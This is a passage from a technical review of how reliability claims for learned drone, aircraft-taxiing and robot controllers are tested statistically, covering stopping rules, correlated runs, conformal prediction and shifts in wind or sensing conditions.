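They applied the rule to twelve frozen policies. Ten came from one training session of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, saved after every million simulation steps. The other two came from SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard algorithm. The rule rejected nine of the twelve within 32 runs. These are the four most informative cases:

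| Policy | Reported success | Approval probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7 million steps | 94.1% | 0.24 | Undecided after 100 runs |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 95.7% | 0.57 | Undecided after 100 runs |
| SAC, 1 million steps | 88.0% | 0.002 | Rejected after 30 runs |
| SAC, 2 million steps | 99.0% | 0.96 | Approved after 74 runs |

The last PPO policy, PPO-10M, succeeded in 95.7 percent of its test runs, so a tester who only compared that rate with the required 95 percent would have approved it. But the Bayesian calculation gives a 43 percent chance that its reliability is below the requirement. This uncertainty has as much to do with the number of test runs as with the policy. Because the observed rate is only 0.7 points above the threshold, it would take about 2,700 runs at that rate to raise the probability that the policy meets the requirement to 95 percent.

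The uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra safe run. Jiang and Yang's rule therefore approves a policy after 58 runs with no failures or 92 runs with one, while Clopper-Pearson needs 59 and 93. With two failures, the rule cannot approve a policy within 100 runs. No sequence of outcomes leads to the reported approval of SAC-2M at run 74. If the first 58 runs were all safe, the rule should have approved the policy at run 58. If any of them failed, approval could not have come before run 92.

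Other figures are also hard to reconcile. The approval probabilities of 0.57 and 0.96 match 96 and 99 safe runs out of 100, but the rule should have stopped testing SAC-2M before run 100. A success rate of 95.7 percent also cannot come from 100 runs. The paper may combine results from different sets of runs. The formulas are correct, so the argument against trusting a raw success rate still holds, but the stopping times are weak evidence of how much testing the rule saves.

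Jiang and Yang used one distribution of operating conditions for every controller to make the comparison fair. They warn that approval under one distribution may not carry over to another, but they did not test this by changing the distribution in any of their experiments.

### Looking at the results before the test is over

The figures of 59 and 299 apply when the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. A tester who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good has several chances to get a pass by luck.

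Jiang and Yang's rule checks the results after every run. If it checked only once, after 100 runs, it would approve a borderline controller, one with exactly 95 percent reliability, 3.7 percent of the time. Checking after every run raises this to 7.8 percent, with 5.1 percent from 58 safe runs at the start and 2.7 percent from a single early failure followed by safe runs up to run 92. If testing had no upper limit and no rejection rule, the rule would be certain to approve this controller eventually.

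A Bayesian would reply that the posterior probability depends only on the runs observed, whatever made the tester stop. That is true if the prior is right, meaning that the reliabilities of controllers submitted for approval are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. But a regulator may want a cap on the false-approval rate for each controller, whatever its reliability, and the posterior probability does not provide one. Jiang and Yang leave it to future work to measure how often their rule approves inadequate controllers in repeated simulations.

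Simulations of other tests show larger effects. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) applies a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 percent to coin-toss data after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and the actual rate is 16.5 percent. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) examines when to replace one robot policy with another. Checking a standard test after every 100 runs, up to 1,200, raised the rate of unjustified replacements to 16.1 percent, about three times the nominal rate. Adding runs after a disappointing result also raises the false-positive rate. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), Snyder, Hancock and colleagues call this inadvertent p-hacking, the practice of continuing an analysis until it gives a significant result. They add that robot experiments often have only 10 to 60 trials, which makes it very tempting to run a few more.

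Some tests let the tester stop at any time. One family works like a bet against the claim that the controller's reliability is 95 percent or less. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each safe run and by 0.01/0.05 after each unsafe run. If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5 percent chance of *ever* reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the stake after every run and approve the controller as soon as it reaches 20. With no failures, approval takes 73 runs, compared with 59 for a test whose length is fixed in advance. With one early failure, it takes 113 instead of 93.

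In *Bayes with No Shame*, a test of this kind reduced the false-positive rate from 16.5 to 3.1 percent. Such tests can also miss real improvements. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, two of them kept unjustified replacements below 1 percent but detected a real improvement of 8 percentage points in only 61 and 86 percent of simulations. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test that needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier ones. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) start with an ordinary fixed-size test. After each observation, they compute the probability that this test would reject the hypothesis once all the data were in, and the tester stops when that probability is high enough.

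Testing a policy in many settings creates the same problem as checking its results many times, since it may pass once by luck. GS and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the settings in a test grid, which can change whether a policy passes. One of their policies, which drives a simulated car, failed 460 of 10,000 noise-free runs, and the limit was a failure rate of 5 percent. For that setting alone, the upper bound on the failure rate at 90 percent confidence would be about 4.9 percent, and the policy would pass. With the chance of error divided among nine settings, the bound is 5.1 percent, and the policy fails.

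### Runs that share a cause

Independent runs are easiest to arrange in simulation. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. Independent runs are much harder to arrange on a test field, because flights in one afternoon share the same weather.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect several reasons why failures cluster. Inputs that cause failure tend to lie close together, so a system that wanders into such a region may stay there for several runs. A first failure can corrupt the software's internal state. Conditions can also get steadily worse, as when an aircraft flies into rough weather. Their model adds one number to the binomial model: $\lambda$, the probability that a run fails if the run before it failed. The chance of $n$ safe runs in a row becomes

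$$R\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)(1-R)}{R}\right)^{n-1}$$

If $\lambda$ equals the ordinary failure rate $1-R$, this reduces to $R^n$. For a controller that is 95 percent reliable, the chance of passing the 59-run test is 4.8 percent. The chance rises to 20 percent with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 70 percent with $\lambda = 0.9$, although the overall failure rate is the same. When failures come in bunches, a short test is more likely to contain none of them, so the claimed 95 percent confidence is false.

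A tester can estimate the damage when the runs fall into groups. If each group has $m$ runs, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 1,000 flights made on ten days, with 100 flights a day and a correlation of 0.1. They are worth about 92 independent flights, and an honest interval around the success rate is about 3.3 times as wide as the binomial formula gives. Flying more often on the same ten days would hardly help. Those flights would measure reliability in the weather of ten particular days very precisely, while the tester wanted to know about the whole year.

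Simulated runs can share causes too. Huang's longer wind record contains only about 165 independent samples of turbulence, so a thousand test runs cut from it would reuse many of the same gusts. Runs also share causes when they repeat earlier starting states. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, repeating 100 robot runs with the same random seeds gave the same number of successes, although 22 runs changed their outcome. Such a repeat improves the estimate of $p(z)$ at those 100 starting states but adds no new conditions from $G$.

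When tests may not be independent, a long run of successes can lower the confidence that an assessor can justify. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who is 75 percent confident, before testing, that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, where the requirement is at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the tests are independent, every safe run raises confidence that the system meets the requirement. If the assessor allows some chance that the tests are positively correlated, the justified confidence rises at first and then falls. A very long series of successes could come from a good system, or from an inadequate one if each test were nearly a copy of the last. After enough successes, the second explanation fits better, because even a very good system should have failed by then if the tests were independent.

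This result depends on a deliberately pessimistic method, in which Salako and Zhao use whichever prior gives the least confidence among all those that agree with the assessor's stated beliefs. The decline disappears if the system may be free of faults, as a simple reactor protection system might be, but the ceiling remains. If the assessor assigns a 70 percent probability to the system being faultless and 10 percent to the tests being correlated, no number of safe runs can justify more than 87.5 percent confidence. A few isolated failures can remove the ceiling, because they show that the test results do not all repeat one another.

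### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction uses a number measured in each run, such as the vertical speed at touchdown, instead of counting safe and unsafe runs. It gives a limit that this number will probably stay within on the next run. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, recommend it for systems with learned components because it needs neither a model of the network nor a formula for the disturbances.

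The procedure is short. Make $n$ test landings and sort the touchdown speeds from lowest to highest. For a failure probability $\delta$, take the speed with rank

$$p = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 landings and $\delta$ = 5 percent, $p$ is 95. The next landing will be no faster than the 95th slowest test landing, with a probability of at least 95 percent. If that speed is below the limit for a safe touchdown, the next landing will be safe with at least the same probability.

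The proof relies on symmetry. If nothing distinguishes the next landing from the 99 test landings, its speed is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 slowest. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution of speeds, even if it has heavy tails.

For a 95 percent guarantee, the conformal rule needs only 19 landings and sets the limit at the fastest speed among them. The binomial rule needs 59 safe runs for a similar-sounding claim because the conformal guarantee is weaker, averaging over possible tests as well as the next landing. If the speed distribution is continuous, there is a 38 percent chance that the fastest of 19 landings covers less than 95 percent of future landings. Tests with higher maximum speeds cover more, which brings the average up to 95 percent. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that the limit from one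 particular test covers at least 95 percent of future landings can use the fastest of 59 landings, the same number as in the zero-failure rule. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simple formula for this stronger guarantee, which adds a safety margin to the rank of the landing used as the limit. The margin is so large that the formula gives no usable limit with fewer than about 640 landings, though they mention sharper versions.

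This symmetry is called exchangeability. Runs are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent runs from one distribution are always exchangeable, and some dependent runs are too. For example, if the same unknown mean wind affects 99 test landings and the next landing, the landings are dependent, but the next one is still equally likely to have any rank by speed. If the tests took place in summer and the next landing is in a winter storm, that landing is likely to be among the fastest, and the 95 percent guarantee no longer holds. Some versions of the method tolerate a bounded shift in conditions, but they have to raise the limit.

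Lindemann and colleagues test the standard method on a simulated robot that has to find two locations with noisy sensors. In 500 repetitions with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples, the limit held in 96.3, 94.7 and 95.7 percent of cases, close to the guaranteed 95 percent. Each repetition drew the calibration and test samples from the same distribution. The experiment therefore confirms the guarantee when the samples are exchangeable, but it was not designed to test the effect of a shift in distribution.

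### More runs, same distribution

The next table gives typical test results at sheltered site A for the landing controller that fails in 0.47 percent of runs there and 3.40 percent at exposed site B. The intervals are two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals.

| Runs at site A | Unsafe runs, typically | Interval for the failure rate | Does it contain B's 3.40%? |
|---|---|---|---|
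| 100 | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16 to 1.16% | No |
| 10,000 | 47 | 0.35 to 0.62% | No |
| 100,000 | 470 | 0.43 to 0.51% | No |

After 100,000 runs, the failure rate at site A is known to within about 0.04 percentage points, but using that rate for site B would be wrong by a factor of seven. Only the smallest test's interval includes B's true rate, and only because so few runs make the interval wide. A million more runs at A would further narrow the interval around 0.47 percent.

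The interval is statistically valid for $R(G)$ with site A's $G$, because the runs are independent and their number was fixed in advance. Its confidence level accounts for the random variation in drawing runs from $G$, but not for any error in $G$ itself. A Beta posterior or a conformal limit computed from the same runs would also leave out that error. Salako and Zhao's method therefore requires each test case to be as probable in testing as in real operation. The 100,000 runs do provide some information about site B, since about 1,000 of them took place in strong wind and about 200 of those failed. The total of 470 failures does not show this, and using the information requires a record of the wind in each run and knowledge of the winds at B.

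GS and colleagues provide an example with an actual learned policy, which moves a simulated four-legged robot. In 10,000 noise-free runs it failed 0.81 percent of the time, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 1.04 percent, well within the 5 percent limit. They then added Gaussian noise to the robot's readings, scaled to 5 percent of each reading's range. The same policy failed 92 percent of 10,000 runs. (All of these failures were uncompleted tasks, which the procedure counts alongside safety violations. The robot never exceeded its safety budget.)

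A different change barely affected another of their policies, the car-driving policy that narrowly missed the 5 percent limit. With a delay of five time steps between command and action, it failed in 4.2 percent of runs, compared with 4.6 percent without the delay. Both policies had gone through 10,000 runs under the original conditions, but those results did not indicate how either policy would respond when the conditions changed.

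## What happens when a controller meets a different wind?

In a simulator, a tester can change the wind model and keep everything else the same. Huang did this for every combination of five training and five test conditions on two drones, and the results differed greatly between the drones. Other researchers have tested policies in stronger winds than those in training, reversed the wind's direction, or moved a controller from the simulator to real air.

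### Five training winds, five test winds

Huang used PPO to train policies to hover 1 metre above the ground. Each policy trained in one of five conditions: no wind, 1-cosine gusts, von Kármán turbulence, turbulence with added vortices and gust fronts, or air from a large-eddy simulation. Huang trained five policies in each condition, differing only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the random draws during training. The simulator drew a new wind for every training episode, so no policy could memorise a particular gust history.

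Each of the 25 policies then flew ten test runs in each condition. A run counted as a crash if the drone touched the ground, tilted by more than 60 degrees or left the test volume. These are the crashes per 50 runs for the 0.83-kilogram racing drone, with a nominal wind of 8 metres per second in the windy tests:

| Training condition | Tested in calm air | In gusts | In turbulence | With vortices | In simulated flow |
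|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gusts | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turbulence | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Vortices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated flow | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Crash rates stayed between 0 and 14 percent. Policies trained without wind crashed in 5 of 50 runs in the simulated flow and 3 of 50 in calm air. Training and testing in the same wind gave no consistent advantage.

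Wind seems to have caused few of these crashes. Together, the 25 policies crashed in 10 of 250 calm runs (4.0 percent) and 41 of 1,000 windy ones (4.1 percent). Crashes varied more with the training condition. The policies trained without wind and those trained in turbulence account for 40 of the 51 crashes, but they crashed in calm air too, so wind may have little to do with it. The total for the turbulence-trained policies would be the same if one of the five had crashed in 44 percent of its runs and the other four had never crashed. Because the table pools the five seeds, it cannot separate an effect of the training wind from chance differences between training runs.

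### Did gust training come first?

Gust training led to the fewest crashes only in calm air, although Huang writes that it "ranks first in every test column". In gusts it tied with vortex training, and in the other three winds the gust-trained policies crashed once in 50 runs while the vortex-trained policies never crashed. Position errors were between 0.29 and 0.30 metres for both groups, too close to rank one above the other.

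The table doesn't show that vortex training is better, either. One crash in 50 runs gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the crash rate of about 0.05 to 10.6 percent, and no crashes in 50 gives 0 to 7.1 percent. Even these intervals are too narrow if crashes cluster in particular policies. Reliably distinguishing crash rates of 1 and 2 percent would take about 2,300 independent runs per group. Huang's rule is to claim a difference only when it exceeds the spread between seeds, and a ranking based on single crashes does not meet that standard.

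He also reports the same ranking on the second drone, which weighs 27 grams. But in turbulence at 8 metres per second, the policies trained without wind had the lowest crash rate of the learned policies on this drone, at 36 percent, so gust training cannot have ranked first in that test. The vortex-trained policies, which did so well on the racing drone, had the highest rate, at 58 percent. With 50 runs per group, the intervals for these two rates are about 23 to 51 percent and 43 to 72 percent. They overlap, so this test is not enough to conclude that training without wind is the best preparation for it.

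The results do support a more modest finding. On the racing drone, policies trained with synthetic gusts, which take little compute to generate, handled the simulated flow about as well as policies trained in that flow. This helps an engineer decide whether to run large-eddy simulations. It is much less useful to someone who has to show 99 percent reliability, because even 50 safe runs out of 50 only show a reliability of at least 94 percent with 95 percent confidence.

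The two classical controllers differed from each other far more than the learned policies did. The PID controller, which still had the gains of the 27-gram drone, a vehicle thirty times lighter, crashed in every windy run. Even in a wind of 4 metres per second, it typically lost control after about 0.2 seconds, while still climbing. Tests in calm air did not reveal this weakness, because the controller's position error there was 0.31 metres, about the same as the learned policies'.

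The other classical controller, a geometric one, computes attitude errors directly from rotation matrices, which avoids the singularities of roll, pitch and yaw angles. With gains tuned on the racing drone itself, it never crashed, and its error in the windy tests was 0.14 to 0.16 metres, about half that of the learned policies. Huang's totals imply only ten runs per condition for each classical controller, rather than fifty, but that still makes 270 runs of the geometric controller without a crash over all 27 test conditions. The PID controller's crashes are therefore weak evidence about whether learned controllers handle wind better than classical ones.

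### How much force the drone has in reserve

Huang explains the difference between the drones by control authority. He estimates that a wind of 8 metres per second accelerates the racing drone at about 0.5 metres per second squared and the small drone at about 8. To stay in place, a drone has to lean into the wind until the horizontal part of its thrust balances this push, while the vertical part still carries its weight. If the push produces an acceleration $a_w$ and gravity is $g$, the tilt angle $\theta$ and the thrust $T$ for a drone of mass $m$ are

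$$\tan\theta = \frac{a_w}{g}, \qquad \frac{T}{mg} = \sqrt{1+\left(\frac{a_w}{g}\right)^2}$$

Huang's simulator makes drag proportional to the speed of the air past the drone, so we can scale his two estimates to other winds. The last wind speed in the table represents a strong gust, three standard deviations above a mean of 12 metres per second with a turbulence intensity of 20 percent.

| Air speed | Racing drone: tilt | Racing drone: thrust / weight | Small drone: tilt | Small drone: thrust / weight |
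|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1° | 1.00 | 22° | 1.08 |
| 8 m/s | 3° | 1.00 | 39° | 1.29 |
| 12 m/s | 4° | 1.00 | 51° | 1.58 |
| 19 m/s | 7° | 1.01 | 63° | 2.18 |
| Limit | 60° | 4.17 | 60° | 2.25 |

These figures are rough and leave out the extra drag from faster rotors. But they show why the wind model hardly matters for the racing drone, which needs only a few degrees of tilt even in the strong gust. The learned policies did not reach maximum thrust on this drone in any of 6,750 test runs, including those at 12 metres per second. The small drone comes close to both limits in the strong gust, and every controller failed on it at 12 metres per second.

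In wind of 8 metres per second, the small drone's crashes depended on the controller as well as on the drone's limited control authority. The geometric controller crashed in only 0 to 10 percent of runs, so the drone had enough thrust and tilt to survive most of them. The learned policies made worse use of the same thrust and tilt, and crashed in 36 to 58 percent of runs.

The comparison also involves only two drones, which differ in more than their reserves. For example, the small drone's policies were trained for three million steps and the racing drone's for one million. A direct test would add weight to one drone or cap its motors, and keep everything else the same.

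On the small drone, the learned policies reached a crash rate of 50 percent at winds between 7.4 and 8.9 metres per second, depending on the wind they were trained in. A tester who is wrong about the wind speed by 1 metre per second could therefore be badly wrong about a policy's safety. On the racing drone, the crash rate did not reach 50 percent at any wind up to 12 metres per second.

### What equal strength leaves untested

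Huang matched the wind models in mean speed and turbulence intensity and kept their length scales comparable, which is the right way to test whether the structure of the wind matters. But when a drone moves to a new site, the wind's strength usually changes too, as it did between the sheltered and exposed sites in the landing example.

The matching is also inexact. In the large-eddy simulation, the nominal wind speed of 8 metres per second applies at a height of 10 metres, but the air averaged only 5.1 metres per second at 1.2 metres, close to the hovering drone. The simulated flow also had up to a hundred times as much power as the turbulence model at frequencies between 0.3 and 10 cycles per second. Even so, the spectra of the thrust commands from the five groups of policies were within a factor of about two of one another, so the policies seem to have reacted similarly whatever wind they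 trained in.

A real vortex can roll a drone over by pushing up on one side and down on the other. The simulator applies the wind's force at the drone's centre of mass, so its vortices can only push the whole drone along. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to expect vortices to be more dangerous than ordinary turbulence of the same strength.

It is also unclear how far the tests went beyond the training winds, because the paper gives the training range as 0 to 8 metres per second in one passage and 0 to 12 in another. If the first range is correct, the tests at 12 metres per second were outside it, and the racing drone's crash rates of at most 12 percent in those tests are better evidence of robustness.

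Wind direction hardly matters when a drone hovers in open air. Among obstacles it can determine the outcome, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *WAND* with a policy that flies a drone through clutter. A small network estimates the wind's push from the last ten sensor readings, about a third of a second of flight. One version of the controller uses the estimate only to correct the acceleration command to cancel the push. The full version also passes the estimate to the policy, which can then choose a route with more room on the downwind side.

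The researchers fixed the obstacles, the start and the goal, applied a steady crosswind of 7.5 metres per second, and flew each version 20 times in each wind direction. The version that only cancelled the wind's push succeeded in 12 of 20 runs in one direction and collided in all 20 when the wind was reversed. The full version succeeded in all 40 runs. Training had included winds of up to 15 metres per second from random directions, so neither direction was new to the policies.

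The simpler version would have succeeded in either 60 or 0 percent of runs in a test with only one wind direction, depending on the direction, and in 30 percent in a test that used both equally. The wind speed and type would have been the same in all three tests. The obstacle layout was probably chosen to bring out this contrast, because the gap between the two versions was much smaller in general tests. Over 12 settings with steady, turbulent, gusty and mixed winds, and 50 randomised runs in each, the full version succeeded 8.3 percentage points more often on average.

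### Winds stronger than those in training

The policy in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* was trained in simulated turbulence with mean winds of 3 to 12 metres per second, then flew without further training at 13, 14 and 15. Drag in this simulator grows with the square of the air speed, so a wind of 15 metres per second pushes 56 percent harder than one of 12. The policy adds thrust and torque corrections to a conventional controller that reacts to position and velocity errors but doesn't accumulate past errors.

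The average tracking error over 90 runs was 1.30 metres, compared with 1.03 metres at 12 metres per second. The worst run averaged 3.8 metres. The conventional controller on its own averaged 5.19 metres. Its error exceeded 15 metres in five runs and reached 47 metres in the worst of them.

The paper attributes those five failures to a limit on tilt. The conventional controller never commands more than 35 degrees, so above a certain air speed it can no longer balance the drag, and the drone drifts away. Based on the paper's mass and drag figures, that speed is about 28 metres per second. The simulator caps the wind at 20, so the drone would have to be flying upwind to reach it. This fits the pattern of failures, which were worst on a back-and-forth survey route with long upwind legs. The 35-degree limit is a software setting, not a limit of the motors, and the learned corrections are applied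 after it, so they may be able to tilt the drone further than the conventional controller could.

This test is easier than it looks for two more reasons. The cap on wind speed removes the strongest gusts, as the paper acknowledges. The policy also relies on a separate network to estimate the wind, and that network had been trained on winds stronger than 12 metres per second, so only part of the learned system was outside its training range.

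O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, tested a larger change in wind, using a real drone in front of an array of 1,296 fans. They collected 12 minutes of training data in six steady winds of up to 6.1 metres per second, then flew the drone in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second. They also tested it in a wind that rose and fell smoothly, unlike any in the training data.

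Their controller combines a fixed learned part with one that adapts during flight. It estimates the force of the air on the drone as

$$\hat f = \phi(x)\,\hat a$$

where $x$ contains the drone's velocity, attitude and motor commands. The network $\phi$ learns in advance how the force depends on these quantities in any wind. The coefficients $\hat a$ describe the current wind, and the controller updates them continuously from its errors in position and in predicted force. A wind that never appeared in training then needs only new coefficients, provided that the network's description still applies.

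The table gives the average position error over six laps of a figure-eight in each wind. Two of the comparison controllers, INDI and L1, estimate the unknown force during flight without a learned model. A third uses the same adaptation rule as Neural-Fly but replaces the network with a constant.

| Controller | Calm | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
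| Neural-Fly | 2.9 cm | 3.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 8.7 cm | 6.9 cm |
| Same adaptation, no network | 5.0 cm | 5.7 cm | 6.9 cm | 11.2 cm | 12.1 cm |
| INDI | 6.3 cm | 5.9 cm | 8.2 cm | 10.1 cm | 10.3 cm |
| L1 | 4.2 cm | 5.2 cm | 11.1 cm | 21.3 cm | 11.6 cm |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind. Its network helped less outside the training range, at least in steady wind. It cut the error by 42 percent in calm air and 35 percent at 4.2 metres per second, but by only 22 percent at 12.1 metres per second. The ranking of the other controllers changed with the wind. L1 was more accurate than INDI in calm air but had about twice INDI's error at 12.1 metres per second, so choosing between them based on a test in calm air would have meant using the less accurate one in strong winds.

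This drone's maximum thrust is only 2.2 times its weight, a slightly lower ratio than that of Huang's small drone. But it weighs 2.6 kilograms, and the same drag accelerates a heavier drone less. A low thrust-to-weight ratio therefore doesn't by itself make a drone vulnerable to wind.

O'Connell and colleagues report tracking errors rather than a failure rate, based on six laps, or about 38 seconds of flight, in each wind. Whether a larger error is unsafe depends on the surroundings. They also flew the drone through gates with about 10 centimetres of clearance, in winds averaging 3.1 metres per second. The average error of 8.7 centimetres at 12.1 metres per second would use up nearly all of that clearance but would hardly matter in open air.

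### From the simulator to real air

Neural-Fly learned from real flights, but many policies learn only in simulation. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, flew one such policy outdoors on an eight-rotor drone weighing about 10 kilograms. Twice a second, the policy adjusts the velocity command of a conventional controller by up to 1 metre per second in each horizontal direction. It had trained in random steady winds with added turbulence.

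The team made five real flights, four on a short E-shaped route and one on a longer route with more turns. They estimated the wind by letting the drone drift at constant height, then repeated the flights in simulation with that wind and Dryden turbulence. The winds were light, about 1.1 and 4.3 metres per second in the two flights whose paths they plot.

In the real flights, the drone strayed from its route by 1.2 to 1.3 metres on average, more than twice as far as in the simulated copies. All five flights stayed within a corridor with a radius of 5 metres, though the longest came within about 1 centimetre of its edge. The corridor used in training was narrower, with a radius of 2 metres, and the drone spent 16 percent of the time outside it on the short route and 21 percent on the long one. All five flights must have left the narrower corridor at some point. The largest deviations on the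 four short flights averaged 4.6 metres and none exceeded 5, so each must have been at least 3.4 metres.

The success rate was therefore 100 percent under one limit and 0 percent under the other. Even the 100 percent result is weak evidence, since five safe runs out of five show only that reliability is at least 55 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The extra deviation may have little to do with the wind. In simulation the drone always faced the same way, but the real autopilot turned it towards each waypoint. The flight data differed most from the simulation when the drone was flying south, opposite to its heading in simulation. The airframe and low-level control software were also different. Coursey and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the change in heading, and five flights in light wind aren't enough to determine how much of the rest came from real wind.

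Tang and colleagues also tested their obstacle-avoiding drone in real indoor flights, using fans that produced winds of up to about 7.2 metres per second. They flew each controller ten times in each of two obstacle layouts. The full version succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, and the version that only cancelled the wind's push succeeded in 13. Two controllers from earlier work, neither of which used the wind estimate, succeeded in 11 and 10. The controllers ranked in the same order as in simulation, but chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between the top two about one time in eight.

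The policy went from simulation to the real drone unchanged, but the network that estimates the wind was first adjusted using about ten minutes of data from separate flights with the real drone. The 18 successes therefore don't show how the system would have performed without that adjustment.

Fan tests could also check Huang's predictions for very light drones. *GustPilot* (2026) tests a learned policy on a 50-gram Crazyflie, a palm-sized research drone, in fan-driven wind of up to 7 metres per second. *Neural Barriers* (2026) uses a 38-gram Crazyflie in wind of 7.62 metres per second, with a controller that keeps retraining on roughly the last minute of flight. These speeds are close to those at which Huang's simulated 27-gram drone crashed half the time. Counting crashes at several fan speeds above and below this range would show whether the crash rate rises as sharply for real drones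 as it did in Huang's simulation.

### When the choice of wind matters

If the conditional reliability $p(z)$ is the same in two winds, a tester can be completely wrong about how often each occurs and still report the correct reliability. The racing drone's policies crashed about equally often in calm air and in wind, so replacing all the calm runs with windy ones would have barely changed their measured reliability.

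If the small drone hardly ever crashes in light wind, moving 10 percent of its runs from light wind to turbulence at 8 metres per second would raise its overall failure rate by about 4 to 6 percentage points.

Before choosing between wind models, a tester can therefore look for the point where $p(z)$ begins to fall. The tilt and thrust formulas give a first estimate from the strongest gust expected in service. Test runs at increasing wind speeds, from several directions and with the actual obstacles and safety limits, can then locate the drop for a particular controller. If the drop lies well beyond any wind the drone will meet, the choice between gusts and turbulence probably matters little. If the drone will meet winds that strong, how often they occur will probably affect the result more than the detailed structure of the gusts.

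How much $p(z)$ can vary between winds depends on the reliability required. A difference of half a percentage point between two winds is usually harmless if the requirement is 90 percent. For a 99.9 percent requirement, that difference is five times the permitted failure rate, and 50 runs in each wind would almost certainly not reveal it.

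## What happens when sensors, actuators or starting states differ from the tests?

Wind pushes on the vehicle directly, whereas a faulty sensor or a slow actuator changes the control loop. The policy then responds to an incorrect state, or its command arrives late or at the wrong strength. Experiments with a taxiing aircraft, a racing car, a drone and a towing kite show that some controllers tolerate such changes far better than others.

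### Perception errors that grow as the vehicle drifts

Suppose a vehicle has to follow a line, and a network estimates its offset $p$ from the line using camera images. The estimate is $\hat p = p + e(p)$, where the error $e$ may depend on the offset. The vehicle moves sideways at a speed proportional to the estimate:

$$\dot p = -k\,\hat p = -k\,[\,p + e(p)\,]$$

If the error is a constant $b$, the vehicle settles at $p = -b$ and drives parallel to the line. If the error is proportional to the offset, $e(p) = -c\,p$, the vehicle's sideways speed becomes $-k(1-c)\,p$. With $c = 0.75$, it still returns to the line but takes four times as long. With $c$ above 1, the estimate has the wrong sign and the vehicle moves away from the line. If $c$ is small near the line and above 1 near the edge of the road, runs that start near the line succeed but those that start near the edge fail.

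TaxiNet is a research neural network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error from a picture taken by a camera on the right wing. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering command. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) aims to calculate the probability that the aircraft eventually reaches an error state. The main difficulty is modelling the camera and the network, because the network's estimates can differ from the true values.

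In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used a flight simulator to find the starting states from which TaxiNet steers a Cessna off the runway, whose edge is 10 metres from the centreline. They rendered the camera image for about a million combinations of position and heading, recorded the steering command for each, and calculated where the commands would lead. They repeated the calculation for a perfect network, so any additional failures had to come from vision.

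Most of the additional failures occurred near the runway edges. When the aircraft is close to an edge and points away from the centreline, the camera captures little of the runway and the estimate is poor. This makes the steering least reliable near the edges, where the aircraft has little room. The dangerous region was larger to the right of the centreline because the camera, mounted on the right wing, has a narrower view of the runway from there.

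Lighting changed which starting states were dangerous. In the morning, an aircraft starting on the right side of the runway, 110 metres along it, followed a painted side marking instead of the centreline and left the runway. It did not do this at night, because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. Chakraborty and Bansal confirmed the cause by covering the marking in the morning images with a patch of runway colour, and the aircraft then taxied safely. When it started near the left edge, 190 metres along, the aircraft taxied safely in the morning but left the runway at night, because the centreline was too dim.

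Other visible changes had little effect. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that the aircraft's own shadow, which falls across the runway in the evening, hardly affected TaxiNet's performance. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) found that an artificial tyre mark drawn on the simulated runway had a negligible effect. Someone looking only at the pictures would find it hard to predict that a painted stripe matters more than a tyre mark.

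Random testing can miss a failure like the one at the painted marking. Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 random simulations to find it once. At that rate, 59 random runs, enough to support a claim of 95 percent reliability if none fails, would miss it about two times in three, and 299 runs would still miss it about one time in eight. The statistical guarantee would be correct, since one failure in 145 runs is compatible with 99 percent reliability, but it would not show that aircraft starting from that part of the runway fail every morning.

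*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, which is stricter than keeping it on the runway. An aircraft that taxied steadily 2 metres to one side of the centreline would fail this requirement on every run without coming near the 10-metre limit.

### A racing car with a safety proof and a real lidar

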